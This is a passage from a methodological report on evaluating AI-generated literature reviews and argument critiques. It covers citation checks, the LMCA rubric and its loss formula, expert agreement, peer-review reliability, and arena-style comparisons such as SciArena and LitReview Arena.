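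Al Kalbani and colleagues also knew which articles mattered most, since only 18 of the 102 discuss the plume in any depth. Most lists don't make this distinction, so a review loses no more for missing a field's founding paper than for missing a minor application. A reasonable approach for a new evaluation is to combine the references of two or three surveys from different research groups, ask experts to add papers before they see the review, and have them mark the few that no good review could omit. The judge should report the score and name the missing papers. An expert should also look at the papers that the review cites but the list lacks, since some may belong on the list.

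### What these checks miss

A review can pass every check so far and still mislead its readers, probably most often because a source is weak. If a review gives Castro's figures without mentioning that her patients chose for themselves, the citation is still fully supported. *Dr.Credit* (2026) explicitly instructs its citation-checking model not to judge a source's authority. This keeps the check simple, but somebody else then has to assess the quality of the evidence.

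A review may also omit a source's caveat. Suppose Adler's paper reports the fall from 20% to 14% and adds, two pages later, that the effect had disappeared after six months. A checker who reads only the best-matching passage will approve the figures and miss the caveat. When the review's conclusions depend on a claim, the judge should also read the cited paper's discussion and limitations.

Retracted papers usually remain online with a working DOI, and the cited passage still matches the review's claim, so the judge has to look for a retraction notice on the publisher's page or in a database such as Retraction Watch. Superseded results are harder to catch, because nobody has to issue a notice when a larger trial contradicts a smaller one. The best way to find them is to search for later papers that cite the original.

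Sometimes the literature itself is wrong. One of the reviews that Al Kalbani and colleagues collected described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer. Several published articles support this description, but the paper that first described the plume defined it as warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. A judge could catch the error only by knowing the field or reading the original paper.

A review can also cite all the relevant papers without offering a view of the field. Claude's review of the plume literature cited 79 of the 102 articles, including all 18 of the most important, while Codex's cited 27, including 13 of those 18. Two experts scored the three tools' reviews without knowing which tool wrote each one. One rated Claude's highest and Codex's lowest. The other slightly preferred Codex's, and gave all three between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight.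 All three reviews also overstated how much the literature agrees, and one claimed "absolute consensus", even though the prompt had forbidden such claims without evidence.

The checking may partly explain the lack of insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues admit that their prompt penalised unsupported statements and never rewarded a justified interpretation, so the tools wrote cautiously. Citation recall has the same bias. The best sentence in the review of text reminders is its opening claim about forgetting and transport, but a strict checker would mark it as unsupported because no single paper contains it.

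It is better to have the model label its own inferences, leave those sentences out of citation recall, and have an expert judge the reasoning. The prompt should define the label, because when Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for labels without defining them, both experts found them unclear.

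## Rating a single argument by hand

Even when the references are accurate, someone still has to judge the reasoning. Cooper and colleagues had experts do this one argument at a time. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs *positions*, which are texts that argue for a claim, with *critiques*, which argue against those positions. Experts rated each critique on seven scales from 0 to 1.

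The positions range from a few sentences to whole blog posts and cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. In the 2025 version, 168 came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Models wrote most of the text in another 68. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded the dataset to 560 positions.

The method relies on the idea that experts who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument is, especially in context. Separate scales can also make agreement easier. Bob's objection about infinite amounts of good is hard to argue with, but it is not very central to Alice's utilitarianism. The objection that utilitarianism gives counterintuitive verdicts about killing one person to save several is more central, but it will always depend on intuitions. Two experts might agree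 on all of this and still give the objections different overall marks out of ten, because they weigh the two qualities differently.

### The seven ratings

| | What the rater estimates | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | They are unimportant to it | It would be noticeably weaker without them | It would collapse without them |
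| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | Not at all | It weakens them substantially | Completely |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | Every statement is wrong | Half the statements are wrong | No statement is wrong |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down the meaning | Hardly at all | The general direction is clear, but much is vague | Reasonably precisely |
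| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | None | Half | All |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one issue | Clearly several issues | Unclear, or a brief second point | One issue |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense | It poses a significant problem | It refutes the position and is otherwise good |

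Some of these words have narrower meanings than usual. *Centrality* depends on what the position claims. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that perfect memory makes AI agents "potentially very dangerous". A critic describes a harmless agent that remembers a lot, and concludes that memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous. If her counterexample works, the strength is fairly high, because she has refuted the claim she attacked. But the position was only that memory makes agents potentially dangerous, so the centrality is very low.

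*Strength* depends only on the reasons a critic gives. "X is false because of A and B" and "X may be false because of A and B" are equally strong. A critic gets no credit for saying that the position's claims are unjustified, unless she says which claims need justification and why. She also gets no credit for reporting that most philosophers disagree with the position.

A critique that makes only true but trivial remarks is worthless but can still get a perfect score for *correctness*. A rater who is unsure whether a statement is true enters her probability that it is. *Clarity* measures precision rather than ease of reading, so a dense but rigorous proof gets 1. Cooper and colleagues included clarity partly because some arguments are so tangled that nobody can find the flaw in them.

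*Dead weight* is for sentences such as "the position doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", when the critic never names a complexity. Bad arguments do not count, because they are at least attempts to contribute. *Single issue* describes the critique but does not measure its quality.

For the *overall* rating, the rater multiplies centrality by strength and then adjusts the result. Insight and good writing might raise a 0.5 to a 0.6. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the surrounding text is unclear and full of errors.

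Raters take the position fairly literally. If its author says only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first system elects more extremists gets a centrality of 0, because the author never said that it was better overall. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They don't mark a critique down for being familiar, and they imagine reading the position without having thought of any objections to it.

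### Centrality times strength

The rubric includes a worked example of centrality. An author argues that X is 50% likely, that Y is independently 50% likely, and that either would imply Z, so Z is 75% likely. If a critic refutes X completely, only Y still supports Z, and the probability of Z falls to 50%. This removes 25 of the original 75 percentage points, so the centrality of X is about one third.

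Suppose the critic only halves the probability of X, to 25%, which is a strength of 0.5. The probability of Z then falls by one sixth, to 62.5%, and one sixth equals 0.5 times one third. The product therefore measures how much of the position the critique removes.

Now suppose that another critic refutes X and also attacks Y, but her attack on Y fails completely. She has attacked everything that supports Z, so her centrality is 1, and her strength drops to one third. The product is still one third, which makes sense because she has done the same damage.

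Raters often divide the same damage differently between centrality and strength, because critics rarely state exactly which claim they are attacking. The argument about Alice's honest but strategic ballot, described at the start of this report, is from a critique of approval voting. Emery Cooper gave that critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall. Comparing only their strength ratings, which differ by 0.27, would hide how closely they agree on the overall damage.

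Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare raters or score models. They kept the two ratings in the rubric because the split helped raters think about a critique and understand one another's ratings.

### The is/ought example

Many philosophers believe that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. The author of one position claims to have done it:

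1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises look descriptive, since the first reports what someone believes and the second says that her beliefs are true.

One critic mistakenly replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports a belief, and someone who thinks that nobody morally ought to do anything could accept it. Another critic replies that the "ought" is in the second premise. Accepting that premise means accepting, among other things, that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to do.

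The critics agree that the derivation fails, so a judge who looked only at their conclusions would give the two critiques equal marks. The three experts who rated them gave the second critique full marks for centrality, strength and correctness. They gave the first a centrality of 1 but strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1.

Cooper and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rate the first critique. The model correctly identified the first premise as describing a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content". It gave the critique 0.9 for strength, 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 overall. Emery Cooper had given the critique 0 for all three.

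To express such a gap as one number, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted loss. It is 0 if two sets of ratings match completely, and 1 is the worst possible value:

> loss = 0.5 × difference in overall rating
> + 0.2 × difference in (centrality × strength)
> + 0.1 × difference in correctness
> + 0.1 × difference in clarity
> + 0.05 × difference in dead weight
> + 0.05 × difference in single issue

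All the differences are absolute, so it doesn't matter which rating is higher.

| | Emery Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
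| **Total** | | | | | **0.73** |

If the expert rates the critique below 0.5 for clarity, the loss becomes half the difference in clarity plus half the difference in the overall rating. This is because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't rate its other qualities reliably.

Most of the 0.73 loss comes from Claude Opus 4 overrating the critique's strength. The formula counts this error twice, because the overall rating starts from centrality times strength. This seems reasonable, since strength matters most in a critique, but it means the loss mainly measures whether the judge could tell if the critique works.

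Emery Cooper's 0 for correctness also looks too harsh. Under the rubric, a 0 means that every statement is wrong, but the critic correctly says that the argument is logically valid. Caspar Oesterheld's 0.2 fits the rubric better. Using his ratings would lower the loss only to 0.71.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the public leaderboard for LMCA instead scores a model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique 0.2 too high doesn't lower this score, but it would give a loss of at least 0.1 under the formula above.

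### How closely the experts agree

Cooper and colleagues tested the ratings on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Linh Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. The raters then discussed their disagreements for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They could revise their ratings only because of a point about the texts themselves, not simply because others disagreed.

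The table shows each rater's average distance from the average of everyone's final ratings, measured by the weighted loss. Each range runs from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 critiques | 0.081–0.127 | 0.058–0.069 |
| The 23 critiques that all six rated | 0.064–0.149 | 0.044–0.065 |

Discussion brought the raters' scores closer together and resolved nearly all the large disagreements. On the critiques where it did, no two raters remained more than 0.3 apart. Raters agreed closely on the strength of at least one critique though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct.

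A second reading may achieve much of this with far less effort. Before the discussion, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings without seeing the other experts' ratings, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges' ratings as she did so, but rechecking her own seemed to help much more than seeing theirs.

The figures make the agreement look somewhat better than it is. The final average includes each rater's own final ratings, which pulls it towards her. People who argue for hours may also converge because some of them are more persuasive, whatever their instructions. The ratings from before the discussion are therefore better evidence of what independent experts would do. On all the critiques that both they and Emery Cooper rated, including those in the test, the three other main raters differed from her first ratings by 0.139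 to 0.159 on average, compared with about 0.21 for GPT-5, the best model at the time.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions can substantially reduce subjectivity, though not eliminate it. This is plausible, but they report no comparable measure of how much the same experts agreed about the conclusions. The test shows that these experts agree fairly well about arguments, but not how much less they would have agreed about conclusions.

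Because the experts' ratings contain noise, even a perfect judge could not match them exactly. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible ratings would score roughly 85 out of 100 on LMCA by the leaderboard's measure.

### Why experts disagree

When raters kept disagreeing, the most common cause was that they interpreted a text differently. For example, they debated which of several claims was the main conclusion of one of the positions, a blog post by Oesterheld. That matters because an attack on the post's opening assumption is more central to some of those claims than to others. Vague critiques also cause disagreement, because a generous reader can see a good objection in them. Cooper and colleagues found this especially with critiques written by models, which sometimes make a correct point and then continue in a way that suggests the model had not understood it. Raters disagreed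 about how much credit the correct point deserved.

A point may also be *priced in*, meaning that anyone who would argue for the position already knows and accepts it. For example, one position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households with fair compensation if necessary. A critic objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The objection is serious, but someone who proposes relocating households presumably knows that this restricts their choice. Oesterheld rated the critique 0.13 overall, and Kastner rated it 0.70.

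The strength of a critique can depend on how much background the rater assumes. Another position is that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic replies that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. On that view the cases are very different, because the child born from the deaf embryo would otherwise not have existed. Many people find the view intuitive, so the reply seems fairly strong at first, but the view has well-known problems. The raters tried to give some weight to both its intuitive appeal and its problems, and didn't always agree on how much.

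Some disagreements between raters come from *intuition pumps*, which are examples meant to produce an intuition in the reader. One author claims that lack of money never makes people less free, because only active interference by others can. His critic compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed her legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Emery Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, and three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Discussion didn't resolve the disagreement, probably because the critique offers little else to a rater who lacks the intuition. The raters tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but they admit that their own intuitions influenced them.

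Raters may have to consider the bottom-line question in other cases too. If an entire position depends on the existence of God, and the critic simply denies that God exists, the rater can hardly judge the critique without taking a view on God's existence. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than interpretation did, but acknowledge that other raters might have found otherwise.

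Some disagreements were easy to settle, such as large gaps in correctness ratings, which often arose only because a rater had misjudged the proportion of true statements at a glance. Strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 are imprecise, and raters who differed by less than 0.3 in that range sometimes could not say why. An evaluator should therefore not give much weight to the difference between critiques scoring 0.45 and 0.55. When one rater gave 0.01 and another 0.1, there was usually a clear reason.

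She can prevent some of the other disagreements before rating starts by choosing positions that state their main conclusion and mention the obvious objections, and by telling raters what background knowledge to assume. Critiques that spell out their reasoning are also safer, because raters are less likely to read their own ideas into them.

### Limits of the dataset

LMCA depends heavily on Emery Cooper, who contributed about two thirds of its 2,140 ratings. If she is unusually strict about a certain kind of argument, a model can score well by being strict about it too. The other raters provide a check on her, but there are only five, and three of them wrote the 2025 paper with her. People who work closely together on the same questions probably share assumptions about what makes a good argument, and those assumptions wouldn't show up as disagreements in their ratings. *Towards a Perspectivist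 Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* found that datasets of rated arguments generally lack social and demographic diversity among their raters, and often include little information about who they were. Cooper and colleagues at least name their raters and preserve the original ratings alongside any revisions.

The experts don't see who or what wrote a critique, but they can often recognise a model's prose. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, so an expert may come to expect a weak argument when she sees that style. There is no direct evidence that this lowered any ratings. An evaluator worried about this could have someone rewrite all the critiques in one style before the experts read them.

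The model-written critiques aren't a fair sample of what models can write, either. Cooper and colleagues generated many, had model judges rate them, and picked from those that the judges disagreed on or rated highly. This is a good way to find difficult cases, but it also selects for bad critiques that models rate highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up study from August 2026, looked at critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower. A model not trained on the dataset gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. The difference may be due to the fluent style of the model-written critiques or to the way they were selected.

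Many positions also have only one critique, or only bad ones. That makes it harder to test whether a judge can pick the best of several objections to the same text, as users often want it to.

### What a whole analysis would need

Some of the rules for rating critiques would give the wrong result for conceptual analyses. Writing a conceptual analysis involves choosing a question, building an answer and defending it, whereas a critic only has to weaken a given position.

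Raters of critiques ignore the critic's confidence when they assess an objection's strength, though overconfidence can lower its correctness rating somewhat. For an analysis, one of the main things to judge is how well the support matches the conclusion. Raters of critiques also imagine that they have never seen the objection before, so a textbook objection can get full marks. An analysis that only repeats the textbook may be accurate and clear, but it gives specialists nothing new.

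Combining the ratings is harder too. If an extra argument in a critique fails, the critique's centrality times strength doesn't fall, because the other arguments still count. But if every step of an analysis depends on the one before, one unsound step leaves the conclusion unsupported. If an analysis needs all five of its steps, and each is independently 90% likely to be sound, the whole argument is only 59% likely to be sound. A rater who averaged the marks for the steps would give it 0.9, so she should first work out which steps the conclusion needs.

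None of the seven ratings covers what an analysis leaves out. A critique can earn a 1 with a single good point, but an analysis that leaves out the strongest objection to its position has a serious gap even if everything in it is true. Raters therefore need the kind of expert guidance described earlier, with a list of the main known objections. They would also need scales for whether the definitions serve their purpose and whether the key terms keep the same meaning throughout.

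An evaluator can reuse the existing method by treating the analysis as a position. The evaluator collects critiques of it from several people and models, has experts rate them, and finds the highest value of centrality times strength. The analysis has failed if that value is 0.9. If it is 0.2, the analysis may be good or the critics may have been weak, so the evaluator should report who the critics were and how long they spent. This method also favours analyses that claim almost nothing, because they are hard to refute, so an expert still has to judge how much a reader would learn from the analysis if it were right.

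## Collecting expert judgments, and what they show

An expert who reads two literature reviews in full and chooses the one she would rather use can consider qualities that no rubric lists. But another expert may prefer the other review, and an evaluator needs to know how often experts disagree before deciding how many judgments to collect. The best evidence on this comes from peer review, where editors have long asked several experts for independent opinions of the same paper.

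### How far reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of peer review, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intra-class correlation for a single reviewer was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17, so reviewers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. These figures may be too high. Studies with more manuscripts found lower agreement, perhaps because researchers were less likely to publish small studies that found low agreement. In an analysis that gave large studies more weight, the mean correlation was 0.23.

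Averaging several reviewers' scores helps. If one reviewer's scores have reliability r, and reviewers' errors are independent, then the average of k reviewers has reliability

> k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Reviewers | Reliability if r = 0.34 | Reliability if r = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Most journals and conferences use two to four reviewers per paper, so their decisions should be fairly erratic, and NeurIPS has twice confirmed that its own are. In 2014, programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two separate committees review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin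 and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of both experiments.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

So about half the accepted papers got in partly by luck. Some of the disagreements were close calls, and disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0% if we count a borderline acceptance and a rejection (or the reverse) as agreement. But the committees agreed least about which papers were best. One set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Experts seem to recognise weak work more reliably than they rank good work, so comparing two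 strong systems will take many more judgments than comparing a strong system with a weak one.

Discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between the two committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. (With three reviewers per committee, 0.575 implies a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer, close to the journals' 0.34.) For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so unanimity among people who have talked to one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

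### Designing the comparison

Experts agree much more closely when they compare two answers to the same question. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature. The software finds up to 30 relevant passages and gives them to two randomly chosen models. The researcher reads both answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one. Because both models work from the same passages, the votes mostly reflect how well the models select material and write, not how well they search.

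The first version of *SciArena* analysed 13,204 votes on 23 models. By the time of a later version, the site had 47 models and over 20,000 votes. The site contains no human-written answers, so it can only rank models against one another.

To measure agreement, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had a second researcher with a similar background judge 400 of the pairs. The two judges agreed on 82% of them, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. When researchers judged their own pairs again after at least two weeks, they repeated 94% of their verdicts. Agreement may be this high partly because the pairs were easy, since the pool included some models that nearly always lost. Comparing two answers also helps because the researcher doesn't have to decide how good an answer must be to pass.

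**Who counts as an expert.** All 102 researchers in SciArena's study had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The results are a good reason to be this selective. Answers were more likely to win when their citations supported them, and more likely to lose when their citations were irrelevant or contradictory. On Search Arena, a similar site open to the public, both kinds of citation made an answer more likely to win, by almost the same amount. Lay readers apparently favor answers that have citations, without noticing, as researchers do, whether the citations support them.

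**Matching experts to topics.** On SciArena, matching is mostly automatic because researchers ask their own questions. An evaluator who assigns the topics has to find out what each expert knows, and people tend to overstate their knowledge when asked. It is safer to ask each expert for papers she has written on the topic, or to have her list, before she sees any drafts, the works that a good review must cite.

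The evaluator should hide who wrote each text by removing names and randomising which text appears on the left. SciArena also converts the answers to plain text with one citation style, so that experts can't recognise a model by its bold type and bullet points, or vote for an answer just because it has them. Hiding authorship is harder when a person wrote one of the texts, since many experts recognise a model's prose. After each expert votes, the evaluator can ask her which text she thinks a person wrote, and then check whether the result also holds among those who guessed wrong.

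**Scores or comparisons**

One expert's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. Asking experts to choose the better of two texts avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the better text is any good. A developer who wants to know if a system is ready for use therefore also needs scores, or at least a "both bad" option.

**Ties.** On SciArena, researchers chose "tie" for 5.6% of pairs and "both bad" for 1.4%. When such votes are common, how the evaluator counts them can matter. Suppose a system wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50. Its win rate is 60% if ties are excluded and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. The evaluator should report both figures, and should report "both bad" votes separately from ties so that two useless reviews aren't counted the same way as two excellent ones.

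**Experts per text.** For ranking systems, an extra vote is usually more informative on a new topic than on a pair that an expert has already judged, because it helps average out differences between topics as well as between experts. A journal editor, by contrast, needs several opinions of each paper because she has to decide about that paper. Even for ranking, two experts need to judge some of the same pairs to show how far they agree. As a rough guide, 100 independent votes measure a win rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 votes to within about 5.

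### From votes to ratings

If every system has met every other system equally often, an evaluator can rank them by their share of wins. Usually some have met stronger opponents than others, and most arenas correct for this with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a rating R and assumes that the probability of A beating B is

> P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

The 400 is a convention borrowed from chess ratings. A computer finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side.

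In LitReview Arena, a study described below, the human-written reviews have a rating of 1668.8 for overall usefulness, and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, has 1449.1. The difference is 219.7 points, so the predicted chance that an expert prefers GPT-5.2's review is

> 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(219.7 ÷ 400)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3.54) = 0.22

The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every system's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 in one study can't be compared with a rating of 1,500 in another.

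The model also assumes that a single number describes a system's strength against every opponent, which is only approximately true. Based on their SciArena ratings, OpenAI's o3 should beat the company's smaller o4-mini about 66% of the time, but in direct comparisons each won 41.7% and the rest were ties or "both bad". An evaluator who mainly wants to compare two systems should look at their direct comparisons as well as their ratings.

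### LitReview Arena

In *LitReview Arena* (ICML 2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues used the same method for literature reviews and included human-written drafts. They started from more than 3,000 surveys on AI published between 2022 and 2025, each with over 50 citations. A model reduced each survey to a topic, and the researchers instructed the AI systems to "Conduct a literature review on" that topic. The main comparison covered nine systems: GPT-5.2, three deep research agents, and five language models without an agent's search and planning.

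The study had 105 annotators with experience of writing papers on AI. They completed a questionnaire about their fields, their publications and at least five papers they knew well, which the researchers used to assign topics. Zhao, Chen and colleagues call this matching precise, but the 107 people who filled in the questionnaire chose topics in about five of its eight broad areas on average, and one of the options was simply "Large Language Models". The lists of publications may have allowed closer matching.

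Each annotator saw two anonymous drafts side by side in random order. She could look up sources and had to explain her choices in writing. The instructions warned her not to reward fluency, a large number of citations or generic remarks about future work. For each of the following questions, she chose draft A, draft B, "tie" or "both bad":

- *Literature coverage:* which draft cites a more complete and appropriate set of papers?
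- *Claim support:* which draft's citations more reliably support its main claims?
- *Structure:* which draft better organises earlier work into categories or comparisons, rather than listing papers?
- *Research suggestions:* which draft identifies more important and less obvious gaps?
- *Overall utility:* which draft would a researcher prefer as a starting point?

The study collected about 3,000 judgments, each covering all five questions. (An earlier version of *LitReview Arena* gives 4,984 in its abstract and about 3,000 in its text, but its main results are the same.) On overall utility, the AI systems won 208 of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts (23.0%). The table compares the human drafts with whichever system came closest on each question. We calculated the predicted win rates from the ratings.

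| | Human drafts | Best system | Gap | Predicted win rate of best system | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 1787.4 | 1632.8 (GPT-5.2) | 154.6 | 29% | 83% |
| Claim support | 1565.6 | 1536.5 (GPT-5.2) | 29.1 | 46% | 56% |
| Structure | 1502.5 | 1322.4 (GPT-5.2) | 180.1 | 26% | 64% |
| Research suggestions | 1521.5 | 1322.7 (Sonar Deep Research) | 198.8 | 24% | 56% |
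| Overall utility | 1668.8 | 1449.1 (GPT-5.2) | 219.7 | 22% | 86% |

Zhao, Chen and colleagues conclude that AI systems lag most in structure and research suggestions, the qualities that depend most on judgment. This fits the complaint that models write annotated bibliographies, and a pilot study in biology found the same pattern for the agentic systems (GPT-5.2 and the deep research agents). The conclusion may well be right, but the main study supports it only for the best systems. On average, its four agentic systems trailed the human drafts by 649 points in coverage and 361 in both structure and research suggestions. In a separate test on some of the topics, a system called Open Deep Research trailed by 134 points in coverage, 144 in claim support and 12 in structure.

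The paper also reports that structure is the best predictor of overall utility, with a rank correlation of 0.99, followed by research suggestions at 0.96 and coverage at 0.90. These correlations are based on only ten entries, the nine systems and the human drafts. The rankings for structure and overall utility differ only in the order of two adjacent entries. Ratings for claim support, which the paper leaves out of this comparison, also give a correlation of 0.96. With so few entries, there is little reason to think that structure matters more to experts than whether the citations support the claims.

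A correlation across systems also doesn't show what experts valued in a particular draft. In both examples the paper describes in detail, the expert preferred one draft for its structure but the other overall. One of these examples also shows that annotators can blur separate questions. An annotator was asked which draft on the brain's dopamine system covered the literature better, and marked one down for not explaining that no unified account of the system exists. The criticism is sensible, but it concerns what the draft said rather than which papers it cited.

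The agreement figures are probably imprecise. All five are whole multiples of 1/36, so they may come from as few as 36 pairs of judgments. If so, the true agreement could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 94% on overall utility, and from about 40% to 70% on research suggestions. Oddly, experts agreed more about which draft was better overall than about which was better on any single quality. They may have preferred the same draft for reasons that the other four questions didn't cover.

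The ratings don't quite fit the votes either. The abstract attributes the 23.0% win rate to "the strongest current systems", but elsewhere the paper applies it to AI systems in general. If human drafts had been compared with all nine systems equally often, the ratings would imply a win rate of only about 5% for the systems. Even if human drafts had been compared only with GPT-5.2, the ratings would imply 22.0%. The actual win rate was higher than both, so unless the paper uses an unusual rating scale, its ratings exaggerate how far behind the AI systems were. The win rate is therefore safer to quote than the ratings.

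The most serious gap in the study is that the paper calls the human drafts "expert-written" without saying who wrote them, how long they took to write or how long they were. They could be all or part of the surveys that supplied the topics. If so, the AI systems were competing with some of the most cited reviews in the field, which may have taken months to write and which some annotators could have recognised. If annotators or students wrote the drafts for the study, the 23.0% has to be interpreted quite differently.

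### A study that favoured the models

In February 2026, *Nature* published a study of OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions by searching 45 million papers. According to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*, 16 experts with PhDs compared its answers with human ones on 108 questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that PhD students and postdocs had written the human answers, and that the experts preferred one version of OpenScholar 51% of the time and another 70% of the time. (The article mistakes the study's set of test questions, ScholarQABench, for the second version.)

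The 51% win rate is practically a tie, but 70% is a clear win, equivalent to a lead of 147 rating points. By comparison, GPT-5.2 trailed the human drafts in LitReview Arena by 220 points. Answers from ChatGPT without OpenScholar's search won only 31% of the time, mainly because they covered too little. According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's developers think language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

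### Why the results conflict

The age of the models can't explain the conflict, because older models should have done worse. The ChatGPT baseline in the OpenScholar study was GPT-4o, which is several generations older than GPT-5.2, but OpenScholar did better against people than GPT-5.2 did. Models newer than GPT-5.2 are now available, so GPT-5.2's 22% is not a good estimate of how current systems would do.

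Length is a more promising explanation. OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 words for one version and 1,447 for the other, while the human answers averaged 424. The *Nature* paper attributes OpenScholar's advantage mainly to the breadth and depth of its information, and it is hard to provide much of either in 424 words. SciArena's researchers also tended to prefer longer answers, although less strongly than users of public arenas. Preferring a longer answer is reasonable if the extra words contain something useful, but the comparison with OpenScholar then partly reflects the fact that the people wrote less. A developer could find out how much this mattered by giving both sides the same word limit. Length could explain the human wins in LitReview Arena only if the human drafts there were longer than the models'.

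The tasks also differed. A researcher who asks OpenScholar a question wants an answer of a few paragraphs, and most of the work is finding the right papers. A review of a whole field also requires a plan, a choice of what to leave out, and some idea of where the field should go next. People may keep more of an advantage over models in writing reviews than in answering questions. The results for Open Deep Research count somewhat against this explanation, since that system was designed for long reports and came within 12 points of the human drafts on structure. It still lost to them overall, though by a smaller margin than GPT-5.2 did in the main comparison.

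How hard the human writers worked is probably at least as important. A postdoc who answers a stranger's question for a study has little reason to spend a week on it, and nobody will cite her answer. Someone who publishes a survey has her name on it, may build her reputation on it, and has co-authors and referees to correct it. Both texts count as "human-written", but we would expect a model to beat the postdoc's answer long before it beats the published survey. This would explain both results if the drafts in LitReview Arena came from published surveys. That is plausible because the topics did, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

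These explanations are compatible, and no study has yet separated them. To do so, researchers could give the same topics to models and to people, ask for both a 500-word answer and a full review, vary how much time the people have, and have one panel of experts judge everything. For now, the most reasonable reading is that models with search can match or beat a specialist's quick answer to a literature question, and that the systems of late 2025 usually lost to human-written reviews of unknown origin. We can't tell from either result how a model compares with a good specialist who has a month to write.

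An evaluator who includes human-written texts in a study should describe the writers as carefully as they describe the judges. Readers need to know the writers' experience with the topic, how many hours they spent, what they were paid, whether they had access to paywalled papers, and whether they used AI. If the question is whether a model can save a research group time, the fairest comparison is between the model's text and what a member of that group would write in the time available.

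## Using a model as judge of reviews

LitReview Arena assembled 105 experts to judge reviews. A developer who changes her system every week cannot do that each time, so she will probably have a model judge them. How far she can trust the model's judgments depends on how she sets it up and on whether anyone has compared its judgments with those of experts on similar texts.

### Setting up the judge

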